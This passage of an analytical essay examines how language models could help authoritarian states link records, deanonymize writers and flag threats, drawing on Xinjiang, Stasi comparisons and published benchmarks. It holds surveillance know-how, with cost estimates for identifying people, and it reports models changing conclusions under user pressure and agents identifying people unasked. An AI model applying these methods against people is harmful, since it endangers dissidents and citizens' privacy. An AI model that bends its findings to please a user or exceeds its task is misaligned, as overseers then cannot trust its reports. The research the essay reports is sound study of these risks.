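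Even where messages were easy to collect, reading them took a lot of work. In 2019 the hacker Victor Gevers found a China Telecom database that archived chats from several messaging services, along with names, identity numbers and locations. According to Deng and colleagues, the system passed the chats to provincial and city police, who screened them and reviewed some by hand. Language models could reduce that work. The database also shows that a state telecoms company, private platforms and the police were already sharing data while civilian departments argued about catalogues.

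China joined its files most thoroughly in Xinjiang, in the far north-west, where the government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims since 2017. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). Human Rights Watch obtained the officers' phone app and had its code analysed for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The platform drew on checkpoints, cameras and existing official records. It directed officers to investigate people who used an unusual amount of electricity or whose phone had gone offline.

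The rules that Human Rights Watch could see in the app were simple. For example, if a car's driver was not its registered owner, an officer was supposed to find out why. Much of the data came from officers who visited homes and typed in the answers, so the platform still depended on a large staff.

Leaked police bulletins published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019 show that in one week of June 2017 the platform produced more than 24,000 names in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent about 15,700 of these people, nearly two-thirds, to what they called education and training. A system that flags people for using too much electricity is bound to pick out large numbers who threaten nobody, but the authorities detained them anyway. In the chain from collecting to acting, interpretation was poor, yet officials acted on the results almost automatically.

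Xinjiang is strong evidence that a Chinese government can combine its records when its leaders want to. Chen Quanguo, who became the region's Party secretary in 2016, made security its overriding task and had the staff to pursue it. Xinjiang is weaker evidence about the rest of China, where officials also have to keep factories running and can't detain people on the same scale. The platform did enormous harm even though it was built before modern language models existed.

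### Command centres and their screens

Chinese cities have also built command centres where officials follow events on large screens. According to Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, the main aim for fifteen years has been to integrate data. Integration began within cities and now crosses provincial borders. Beijing, Tianjin and the surrounding province of Hebei share data, as do Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang. Together the two regions have about 283 million people, so Weber concludes that the Party can monitor a fifth of the population "via a single pair of screens".

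He also reports that cities and provinces bought from different firms, so their systems do not always work together, and that police software is often incompatible with that of other city services. The two observations are easier to reconcile if the screens mostly display summaries. A map of traffic and crowds in two provinces requires each to send a feed, whereas a file on Kos that includes her detention in one province and her train journeys in the other would require them to share records about individuals. Weber's account is much stronger evidence that provinces send feeds than that they share individual records.

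The regional centres still challenge the expectation that provinces will not readily share data with one another. Higher authority may explain this, at least around the capital, because Xi Jinping has personally promoted the integration of Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei since 2014. Information from Tibet, by contrast, still passes through layers of officials.

Newer systems can do more than display data. Weber writes that police using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek can search hundreds of thousands of cameras for someone in a green hoodie. In March 2025 the computer maker Lenovo introduced a system in which one AI agent coordinates others that run parts of a city, starting in Yichang and Wuyishan. An agent of this kind could in principle block a protester's travel without an official asking the transport department. Humans still set the agent's goals and approve crucial decisions. Weber's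 description of agents that confine demonstrators and assign them community service is hypothetical.

An AI agent would help most where several departments have already agreed to connect their systems. It could also make agreement harder to reach, because a transport department that lets another office's software cancel tickets gives up control of a service as well as sharing its records.

### Whether fragmentation is wearing down

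Order 809 repeats much of what the General Office demanded three years earlier, in 2022. In both years officials complained of duplicate collection, poorly managed catalogues and data that did not match what other departments needed. The 2022 guidelines had already forbidden groundless refusals to share data and new private channels between departments. China Brief concludes that the Party considers the past decade's steps insufficient. Chen Jinbo, writing in 2025, still finds "information islands" widespread inside government.

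Repeated complaints about data sharing are compatible with steady progress. Suppose a city has ten departments, each of which could use data from the other nine, making 90 possible connections. If five of them work in 2016 and 45 work in 2025, the number has grown ninefold, but half are still missing. Departments may complain more than before, because they now depend on one another's data and notice the gaps.

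Officials' interests also shape how they describe the problem. A data bureau that wants more authority will stress the remaining barriers, while a city seeking recognition will stress the ones it has removed. The government's ambitions have also grown. In 2017 it wanted departments to list their data, and by 2025 it was forbidding them to collect data that another department already had.

Figures for how many requests departments refuse, and how long the rest take, would help to settle the question, unlike the official counts of datasets and lookups. The problems that persist are better evidence than those counts. Complaints continue about ministries that will not return data to localities and about disputes between regions with different policies. In both cases, the bodies involved have no common superior below Beijing. Where one leader controls all the offices involved, as in Chuzhou or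 within a city's police, integration has moved quickly. So the gap seems to be closing from the bottom up, and most slowly between the large vertical systems that Lieberthal described in the 1980s.

AI might speed this up by making shared data more valuable. If a model can find undeclared property in the land registry's records overnight, a tax office has more reason to ask for them, but the registry also has more reason to withhold them or demand something in return.

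### Informers, rival agencies and Weber's reply

Pei, a political scientist, thinks platforms matter less than people. In a passage that Weber quotes, he credits a network of millions of informers and spies, "more than cameras or artificial intelligence", with enabling Beijing to suppress dissent. At the Stasi's ratio of one informer for every 89 inhabitants, China would have nearly 16 million informers. Pei also thinks the surveillance system needs so much labour partly because the Party does not want to rely on a single agency, so several organisations watch society and one another. If he is right, some of the duplication that data officials complain about is deliberate, at least among the security services.

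The number of people involved at street level supports Pei's argument. By the end of 2016, 93 percent of communities and villages had adopted grid management, which divides a neighbourhood into small cells, each with a supervisor, a police officer and assistants who report through a phone app. In one Beijing district, the authorities recruited hundreds of couriers as volunteers. Deng and colleagues also find that the grid reports are slanted. Grid staff may exaggerate or even invent small problems, such as dirty restaurants, to take credit for solving them, and may leave out mass protests. These distortions carry over into any platform that combines the reports.

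Weber accepts much of Pei's account of the past, including the importance of a police officer's knock on the door, but argues that AI is taking over both surveillance and enforcement. Devices already outnumber police officers and informers, and drones can follow protesters. In March 2025 the police in a district of Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot as part of a network of drones, two- and four-legged robots and driverless cars. Weber expects such machines to make arrests eventually.

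At present they may identify suspicious behaviour but cannot arrest anyone, and the police follow a maxim of "digital assistants, not digital deciders", so replacing human enforcers is still a forecast. Weber's argument about information is stronger, because phones and chat archives already record much of what an informer would once have reported. They miss conversations between people who have left their phones at home, which only someone those people trust can report.

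He also argues that AI would give leaders the independent check on their security services that rival agencies were meant to provide. Data from cameras and sensors, he says, reaches senior officials within moments, before local bureaucrats can embellish it. This is plausible for events that a camera can record. If a county chief reports a quiet week while cameras show a crowd outside his office, senior officials can see the discrepancy. A camera is less useful for judging whether one security service is exaggerating a conspiracy to discredit another.

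Rivalry between agencies also protects leaders from the ambitions of any one of them, and a stream of data does not replace that protection. Weber expects the Party to set up a national command centre soon. Whoever runs it will decide what it shows, so one agency could gain the monopoly that the old arrangement was meant to prevent. If Beijing gives the centre to the Ministry of Public Security and lets the other services' systems decline, Pei's argument about deliberate division will look much weaker. A centre run by a small Party office, with the services still competing beneath it, would fit both Pei's account and Weber's.

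Weber thinks successful surveillance could endanger the Party. Citizens have long blamed local officials for their troubles, which protects the leaders in Beijing. Once people believe that those leaders can see everything, they may ask why Beijing does nothing about their complaints. A leader might therefore prefer not to see some things, or at least not to let people know he has seen them. Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, also warns that the Party's growing use of AI in internal security might create new vulnerabilities while removing old ones.

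A 2024 episode in Henan illustrates Weber's other worry, poor judgment. Tens of thousands of students, most of them waving the national flag, took to cycling 65 kilometres by night from Zhengzhou to the old city of Kaifeng to eat breakfast. The authorities could follow the rides with cameras and drones, and they let them continue for weeks. When the bicycles blocked the highway in early November, officials abruptly shut the rides down.

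## Tests of language models at linking and reading records

China's Ministry of Justice blamed poor data sharing on departments that were unwilling, afraid or unable to share. Controlled tests of AI can measure only how far software solves the last of these problems. To close this technical part of the integration gap, software must decide whether two records refer to the same person, find the database that holds a fact, retrieve it, and read text that nobody has sorted into fields. Researchers have tested language models on all of these tasks, nearly always with public or invented data, because they need to know the right answers.

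### The arithmetic of a match

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a statistical theory of record linkage in 1969, and *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) describes their method as the most widely used.

*The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the free matching program Splink, explains how the method weighs each field of a record separately. For each field, *m* is the chance that the two entries agree if the records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move, marry and make typing errors. The chance that the entries agree if the records belong to different people is *u*. If the field agrees, the program adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the score. If it disagrees, the program adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. The score is in bits, and each extra bit doubles the odds that the records match.

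Suppose the police in a country of 16.7 million people, about the population of East Germany, want to find Irena Kos in the register of residents. Before the program compares anything, the odds that a given entry is hers are about 1 to 16.7 million, or minus 24 bits. The table uses invented but plausible probabilities for a case in which her name, birth date and town all agree.

| Evidence | Chance of agreement, same person (*m*) | Chance of agreement, different people (*u*) | Bits |
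|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | | | −24.0 |
| Name agrees | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.9 |
| Birth date agrees | 0.98 | 1/25,000 | +14.6 |
| Town agrees | 0.9 | 0.01 | +6.5 |
| Total | | | +7.0 |

Seven bits correspond to odds of about 125 to 1, or a probability of just over 99 percent.

If a clerk misspelled her name and the program counts any difference in spelling as a disagreement, the name subtracts 4.3 bits instead of adding 9.9. The total falls to minus 7.2, or odds of about 1 to 150 that the entry is hers, and the program rejects the right entry. About seven other residents share her birth date and town by chance, and their names don't match either, so her entry scores no higher than theirs.

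Better programs give partial credit for similar spellings. If a near miss occurs in 3 percent of comparisons between records of the same person, and in 0.2 percent of comparisons between strangers, it adds 3.9 bits of evidence for a match. The odds for Kos are then about 2 to 1, which is too uncertain to either accept or reject the match. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) describes how the Fellegi-Sunter rule sends such doubtful pairs to human clerks, and keeps the number of these pairs as low as the chosen error rates allow. A state with messy records therefore needs more staff just to link them.

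Partial credit for similar names does not help with Kos's detention record, because the police have her maiden name, which looks nothing like her married one. Only other information can help, such as a former surname in the register or a national identity number like China's.

The arithmetic can also overstate the evidence for a match. According to Splink's guide, the method assumes that the fields are independent. If half the families in Kos's town had the same surname, the method would count much of the same evidence twice when both surname and town agreed.

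### What language models add

Traditional matching programs compare characters, so they can detect that "Kos" and "Koss" are nearly the same but treat "docker" and "stevedore" as unrelated. A language model has learned which words people use in similar ways, so it can treat the two as close in meaning. It can also recognise that "3 May" and "03.05." are the same day, pick a name out of a paragraph, and compare records in different languages.

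This matters most for text that was never meant for a database. The factory officer may have written only about "the lathe operator with a sister in the port", and a model with the staff list could work out whom he meant. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out that a model asked who is organising a protest can find a person whose messages never contain the word "protest". An officer could ask that question in ordinary language and would not need a trained researcher, as the Stasi did.

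### Matching records

Researchers usually score matching programs by F1, which combines the share of the program's matches that are correct (precision) with the share of true matches it finds (recall). A perfect score is 100.

*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) presents EnsembleLink, a program that combines language models with ordinary spelling comparisons and needs no examples of correct matches to learn from. One test used 2,000 North Carolina voters who had changed address, and each program had to find them among a million records by name and birth year. Other tests used records that people had filled in differently, or names written in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Russian or Spanish in one source and English in the other.

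| Task | EnsembleLink (F1) | Splink (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who had moved | 97.5 | 97.4 |
| Companies, products and other records with added errors | 83.2 | 66.3 |
| Occupations as census-takers wrote them, matched to official titles | 53.9 | 26.2 |
| Place names in six languages, with country and region | 95.1 | 31.8 |
| People, organisations and places in six languages, name only | 75.9 | 3.7 |

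On clean records, language models barely improved on a method from 1969. Dasanaike also altered records one error at a time and found that the older programs coped well with misspellings, nicknames and missing middle names, but failed when someone swapped the first and last names or typed the whole name into one field. So a state does not need a language model to find someone under a misspelt name, but it might need one if half its files were in another script or if each office laid out its forms differently.

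The gap also narrows when records contain more fields, so the countries with the best registers have the least to gain from using the new tools to link records.

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) is the fairest test for the older programs because it resembles real investigative work. It used 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources, including sanctions lists and company registers. For most pairs, analysts had already judged whether both records referred to the same person, company or ship. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 99.0, against 91.3 for the rule-based program used until then.

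These scores understate the difference. In about a third of the pairs, the match followed automatically from another match, and a program that called every pair a match would have scored 87. Judging by the error rates that Smith and colleagues report, the rule-based program wrongly merged about 60% of the non-matching pairs, and GPT-4o about 4%. The rule-based program's operators had deliberately set it to merge too much because analysts would check the results, so a good model could save a lot of checking. In one case, the rule-based program rated two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons as an almost certain match because they had the same name, though they had different identity numbers and fathers.

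Smith and colleagues tested only pairs that software had already picked out as possible matches, so they did not test whether models could find the right record among those of a whole country. They also found that models still missed genuine matches between names in different scripts. Similarly, Dasanaike found that EnsembleLink did far better than the older programs across languages but still missed about three in ten of the matches. Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026), in *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, found that general models often struggled with Indian identity records, where clerks write the same name in several ways. They got better results by first training a model on how the parts of a name fit together. A government with many examples of its own citizens' names could do the same.

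### Finding out who someone is

Some links between records are missing because people wrote without giving their names. Anthropic has caught users building systems to identify and monitor dissidents, but controlled tests measure accuracy better because the researchers know who each person is.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether models can infer personal traits from text. The researchers read the comments of 520 Reddit users and recorded what they could tell about each person's age, sex, income, location and four other traits. They then gave the comments to nine models. GPT-4 did best, matching 85.5 percent of the researchers' labels on its first guess. It inferred, for example, that someone who complained about waiting for a "hook turn" lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. When the researchers removed places, names and dates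 with a commercial tool, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55 percent of the time, down from 86 percent.

Staab and colleagues assigned the labels using their own judgment and left out those they were least sure of. The test therefore measured how often a model agreed with a careful reader, but not how often both were wrong. Still, GPT-4 is now several generations old, and its result was already good enough to be useful to an investigator.

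A model can infer some traits from little more than a name. Dasanaike gave models the names and home districts of Lebanese voters from the seven largest religious sects, with equal numbers from each. The best model identified the sect correctly in 66.5 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent for random guessing. It recognised 97 percent of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34 percent of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other groups. A government that had never recorded religion could use such a model to identify almost all members of some minorities, but it would also assign many people to the wrong sect.

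In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent with access to the web could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The users had all linked to their own LinkedIn pages, which give people's names and careers, but the researchers removed the links and other obvious clues before the test. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest.

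In a larger test, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Software summarised what each person had written, found the most similar candidates, and had a model judge whether the best one was the same person. When set so that 99 percent of its answers were right, the system found 45.1 percent of the matching accounts. An older statistical method, which compared lists of attributes such as employer and city, found 0.1 percent.

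Lermen and colleagues warn that they probably overestimated how many people such a system would find in practice, because their test users had posted links to their own career pages and so had little interest in hiding. In their tests on Reddit users who discussed films in two separate communities, the system matched about 3 percent of those who had mentioned one film in both and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. People who write little are therefore much harder to identify, and citizens who keep quiet out of fear reveal less about who they are as well as what they think.

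Increasing the pool of Hacker News accounts from 1,000 to 89,000 reduced the share found only from 68 to 55 percent, with 90 percent of answers right at both sizes. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45 percent for a million accounts, but nobody has tested that.

Agents also seem to do well with few clues. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated a well-known exercise in which researchers identify people from anonymous film ratings. In the version with the fewest clues, agents identified 79.2 percent of the people, compared with 56.0 percent for the classical method. The agents sometimes linked records to people without being asked. An office that lets an agent search files for one purpose may therefore learn who is in them, even if its access rules forbid looking people up.

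AI agents sometimes find relevant evidence and still name the wrong person. *AgentDoxx* (2026), a set of 822 invented interviews that draw on public facts about real people, is meant to help researchers study why. In a police file, this mistake is more dangerous than a failure to answer, because it comes with reasons that look convincing.

A patient investigator could do most of these tasks. In MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026), Nico Dekens of ShadowDragon, which makes intelligence software, says the models are "doing what a competent investigator would do". According to the article, some tasks, such as identifying a writer's native language, would be hard for anyone but an expert.

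### Questions that need several databases

Once someone has linked the records, an officer still has to get answers out of them. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, interviewed six companies that were building agents to answer questions from data, then wrote 104 questions that reproduced the difficulties the companies had described. Each question needed at least two databases. In many cases the same item had a different identifier in each database, or the answer had to be extracted from a sentence. One question asked how many large contracts the US Department of Defense had awarded, when the database gave some amounts as "1.5M" and others in words.

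The best agent gave the right answer in 57 percent of attempts. The agents usually chose the right data, and about nine in ten wrong answers came from a poor plan or faulty code. When an answer was in free text, they nearly always wrote code to search for fixed patterns instead of reading the passage. That suggests some failures would be easy to fix. AI companies have also released stronger models since.

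An officer who relied on the tested agent would have been given wrong answers four times in ten without knowing which they were. He could easily ask several times and compare the answers, but an agent that misinterprets a database may make the same mistake every time. Ma and colleagues also left out open-ended questions, such as why sales are falling, because these have no single correct answer. Many of the questions that matter most to a security service are open-ended, such as why dockworkers are angry and whether factory workers will join them.

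Companies usually know which databases they have, but officials in a large state may not. *DSABench* (2026) tests whether agents can choose the right databases for a request. It has 815 requests and a catalogue of 303 databases, and 618 of the requests need several databases. The problem is much larger in China, where the national data catalogue had more than three million entries in 2022. An agent could search such a catalogue faster than any official, but it could not find a database that a department had left out of it.

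### Reading and judging

Finding a fact in a report is easier than judging what it means. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026) contains 5,525 questions about 415 geopolitical and strategic intelligence reports. According to its introduction, it is unclear how reliably models can answer such questions. Even a perfect score would not prove much about a model's usefulness to a secret police force, because professional analysts had already made sense of the events in those reports, while an informer's account of a canteen conversation is much rawer material.

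The evidence on more demanding analysis is less favourable. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review, discusses an evaluation that tested models on each stage of an analyst's work on hacking attacks. The models could sort material and produce structured drafts, but none wrote a report that analysts would accept on a complex question of who was responsible. The review also finds no evidence on whether AI-written reports lead to better decisions, which a ruler would want to know. Models have improved quickly, so the finding about quality may already be out of date, but the lack of evidence about decisions is harder to fix.

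Language models, like human analysts, can be pressured into changing their conclusions. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports a test of 14 leading models on drawing conclusions from data. The models most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change their conclusions when the user pushed them in a particular direction. A district chief who had told the capital that his factories were calm might therefore be able to get a model to confirm it.

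This does not make models worse than human subordinates, who have careers to protect and may tell their superiors what they want to hear without being pushed. The capital could give every district the same neutral instructions, forbid changes, and run the same files through the model a second time, which it could not do with a thousand local analysts. But this works only if someone in the capital wants to hear unwelcome answers, and the person who writes the instructions may not.

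Readers may also be unable to check what a model has written. Just Security notes that models can invent facts, give different answers to the same question and make claims that nobody can trace to a source. It says a system can make a model cite documents from a chosen collection, but considers this unproven in intelligence work. A citation to page three of the factory report would help a police officer with Kos's file, because he could read that page in a minute, but he would be less likely to notice what the model had left out.

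### The cost of reading a million messages

Staab and colleagues recorded that reading 5,814 comments took them about 112 hours, or a little over a minute each. At that rate, one person would need about 19,300 hours to read a million messages, or nearly eleven years of full-time work. At $10 an hour, that would cost about $193,000. Profiling someone takes longer than skimming for signs of a strike, but even at ten seconds per message, an analyst would need about 2,800 hours, at a cost of about $28,000.

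AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text usually a little shorter than a word. If a message, the instructions and the model's short answer total 250 tokens, a million messages take 250 million. Prices vary widely between models and change often, but at $1 to $10 per million tokens, the total is $250 to $2,500. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of the cost of the quickest human reading. Staab and colleagues estimated in 2023 that models were about 100 times cheaper than people, which is in the same range, and 240 times faster.

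Investigating a person costs more than reading a message. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each person their agent tried to identify. At that rate, the 1,170 inquiries that overburdened the Stasi's Gransee office in 1988 would cost about $1,200 to $4,700. Investigating all 16.7 million people in the hypothetical country would cost $17 million to $67 million, which most governments could afford. However, the agent could search the web for its answers, while much of what the Gransee officers wanted to know had to come from people's neighbours.

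People would still have to check the results. If the model flagged 1 percent of the million messages, an analyst who spent a little over a minute on each would need about 190 hours, at a cost of roughly $1,900, which is about what the model itself might cost. If it flagged 5 percent, checking would take five times as long. The number of false alarms would depend on how rare real threats are, but the main expense would shift from reading every message to checking the flagged ones.

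### Secret archives and missing files

State archives are probably harder to use than the data in these tests. Ma and colleagues could not publish real company data, so they took public datasets, which are usually clean, and damaged them on purpose. Citing earlier research, they call models' performance at writing queries for companies' private data "abysmal". An old police archive has decades of abbreviations, code names and changes of procedure that no public text explains.

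Models may also have seen some of the test data during training. Dasanaike addressed this by including voter files from Alabama and South Carolina, which never appear publicly online, and the models kept their advantage in guessing race from names. That is more reassuring for names, which follow general patterns, than for secret files, where the model must understand how one particular office worked. A government could train a model on its own archive, as Chourasia and colleagues did with Indian names, if it had people who knew what the old entries meant.

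Tests also rely on the records being true. If an informer who disliked Kos falsely accused her of planning a strike, a model could link his report to the right woman, summarise it correctly and make the false accusation easier to find. With joined files, it might also flag three other reports that contradict his, but only if someone had written them.

When an office withholds its data, a program has to recognise that the right record is missing. Dasanaike removed the correct record for one in five people and found that EnsembleLink still linked 6.5 percent of those voters to somebody else. For names in other languages, the figure was about a third. If the railway authority withheld its records, a program like this might attribute another woman's journeys to Kos. An operator can prevent most such mistakes by accepting only the safest matches, but would then miss many genuine ones. Lermen and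 colleagues estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a counterpart, their method could get nine in ten of its answers right but would find only about 9 percent of the true matches.

An empty search result can also mislead an officer. If the railway's records are missing and he doesn't know it, he may conclude that Kos never left town.

AI can sometimes work out what an office refuses to share, because there is often evidence of it elsewhere. Kos may have written to her sister about the train, or posted a photograph of the harbour. An agency that once had the only record of people's journeys would lose some of its bargaining power if the police could reconstruct most of them from messages. This may matter more than better matching, but it works only for facts recorded elsewhere, and nobody outside the police is likely to have a copy of an informer's report or an open case file.

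Suppose the state needs all three of Kos's files to understand what she is doing, each office releases its records 80 percent of the time, and the software links the files correctly 90 percent of the time. The state would then have a complete picture about 46 percent of the time. Software that linked the files correctly 99 percent of the time would raise this to 51 percent. Keeping the old software but getting each office to release its records 95 percent of the time would raise it to 77 percent.

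## Tests and arguments on prediction: rare threats and distorted data

The tests of linking and reading started with something specific, such as a person to find or a text to understand. Rulers also want to predict which worker will organise a strike or which city will riot. There are two arguments that joined files and faster reading do little to help with prediction. One is that real opponents are too rare to pick out, and the other is that fear and ambition distort the data.

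### Ten threats among a million people

A system that predicts threats gives each person a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a person draws police attention. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Lowering the threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people. They argue that better engineering can shift this trade-off but never remove it.

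In their main example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it judges 99 percent of both groups correctly, it will probably flag all ten threats, along with 1 percent of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. So roughly one in a thousand flagged people is a threat.

Identifying a future threat is much harder than finding Irena Kos in a register, and the scoring method used for record linkage can show why. The odds that a random person in the example is a threat are about 1 to 100,000, or minus 16.6 bits. A flag from the system adds 6.6 bits, which raises the odds to only about 1 to 1,000, whereas Kos's name, birth date and town together added 31 bits. Ordinary behaviour seldom separates a future strike leader from his workmates as sharply as a birth date separates one resident from another.

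A system that was 99.999 percent accurate would produce only about ten false alarms, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic". But a system can reach such accuracy only if the data contain enough information. They might if a strike leader has described his plan to a friend in writing, but they cannot if a machinist will join a walkout because of an argument he has not yet had.

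A test by the US National Security Agency showed the same trade-off. According to Popular Science's *Can the NSA's Machines Recognize a Terrorist?*, the agency used phone records from seven known terrorists and 100,000 random users. It gave a program the records of six of the terrorists and tested whether it could find the seventh among the other users. The program could reduce its false-alarm rate to 0.18 percent only by missing half of its targets. Even at that rate, it would have flagged about 99,000 innocent people among the 55 million phone users in Pakistan whose records the agency had. The share of missed targets is very uncertain because the test included so few known terrorists, but the false-alarm rate comes from a large sample.

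Whether 10,000 false alarms would overwhelm a police force depends on its size and how often it scans. In the Stasi's Gransee district, a single scan would have flagged about 435 innocent people. The overstretched district office could have investigated that many once a year, but monthly scans would have produced about 5,200 false alarms a year, far more than it could handle. Investigators who find nothing in 999 cases out of 1,000 may also become less careful and miss the real threat.

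### A second check on every alert

An AI model could review each alert before a person sees it. If the review is also 99 percent accurate and its mistakes are independent of the original system's, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms to 100. About one flagged person in eleven would then be a real threat, which is a workable list for a police force.

The gain shrinks if both checks make the same mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for the share of cases that two checkers both get wrong. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share is *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). If both error rates are 1 percent, the share is 0.0001 + 0.0099*ρ*.

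Gorbett and colleagues had 15 language models judge true and false statements. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.25 when the models gave written answers. When the researchers read the judgments from the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 for models of the same family. The table applies these figures to the million people.

| Correlation between the checks' errors | False alarms left | Real threats among those flagged |
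|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.25 | about 2,600 | 1 in 260 |
| 0.36 | about 3,700 | 1 in 370 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

These figures are rough, because the models in the study made far more mistakes than one in a hundred, and nobody has measured the correlation for police files. Still, even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit that an independent check would bring.

Adding more models helps little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine leading models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with 100 people's answers. The nine models carried about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together.

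Better models may not solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors. Models' errors also coincide in forecasting, which is closer to what a security service wants. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

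Two checks can also fail together because they use the same evidence. If one model flags Kos because of her petition and her trips to the port, a second model given the same petition and tickets will probably flag her too. But an officer who visits her sister learns something new. A reviewer that can search other files is therefore more useful than one that only rereads the alert, and this gives the state another reason to connect its databases.

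Computer security teams already face a similar problem because their software raises many alerts about possible hacking, most of them harmless. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave AI agents 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack and let them search the surrounding logs. Each of the five common designs tested dismissed at least 40.4 percent of the 225 alerts that belonged to the attack. The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. One design dismissed 98.6 percent of the real alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3 percent when at least one search found something.

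Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent investigates, another challenges its conclusion and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. It missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts and wrongly passed on about 1 percent of the harmless ones, at a cost of about 11 cents per alert. If it did as well on the million people, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms to roughly 120 for about $1,100, and would probably pass on all or nearly all of the ten threats.

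That would answer much of the rarity argument, but the test was easier than finding political opponents. In the sample, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that harmless activity never triggered. A program that passed on only those alerts would have missed five attacks and raised no false alarms. Three of the seven alerts the new system missed had log entries identical to harmless ones. Political cases are more like those three, since a trip to plan a strike produces the same train ticket as a visit to a sister.

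Other tests give mixed results. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 sorted 98 of 100 alerts correctly in one set and 34 of 35 in another, and recognised all 80 harmless ones. But a model that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless alerts would have had about a 45 percent chance of getting all 80 right, so the test was too small to establish the accuracy that a mass scan needs. Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated a very large company's computer systems, where a language model removed 90 percent of the false alarms but also 31 to 44 percent of the real attacks it reviewed. In the example of a million people, such a model would leave 1,000 false alarms and six or seven of the ten threats. Review by a language model can therefore greatly reduce the work, but it also involves a tradeoff between false alarms and missed threats.

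### What repression does to the data

The calculation so far has assumed that the system learned from good data. The political scientist Eddie Yang doubts that an authoritarian state can supply it. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, he argues that people who fear punishment reveal less about what they think, so AI trained on their words performs worse as repression increases. He calls this the authoritarian data problem. His argument applies the theory of preference falsification to machine learning.

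Farrell (2023) describes the experiment in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity. AI censorship became less accurate as repression rose. Adding more data of the same kind barely improved accuracy, but adding Twitter posts by Chinese speakers about similar subjects improved it significantly.

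The fall was larger in political crises. Yang's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), attributes this to people revealing their true preferences at such times. Suppose a model learns from what Kos's workmates post in a year. After the factory dismisses two of them for complaining, the others write about football. A million more of these posts would teach the model little about the workers' grievances. When an explosion kills a colleague, hundreds of workers post angry messages unlike anything in the training data, so the model is least reliable when the government needs it most.

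Yang and Roberts's earlier paper, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), found traces of censorship in the text that language software learns from. It compared word embeddings, which represent a word's meaning by the words that appear near it. Embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, linked concepts such as democracy and collective action with very different adjectives than embeddings trained on the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia did.

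Yang's experiment concerns the censorship of public posts, so it is weaker evidence about surveillance in general. A security service can also read private messages and track movements and purchases, which people may find harder to disguise. It can notice that something has happened without classifying every post. If hundreds of workers at one factory suddenly start posting at midnight, an official can see the jump in numbers even if the model rates each post as harmless.

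Distorted data probably does the most harm when a government tries to measure the mood of a whole city. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) describes a Chinese industry that does this. By 2016 online opinion was already moving faster than the industry's analysts could follow, and AI is now taking over much of their work. The rarity of opponents matters little here, because the analysts need to be right about the city as a whole, not each person in it. But if residents are afraid to complain, AI will give the government an inaccurate picture sooner.

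### Models trained on the world's text

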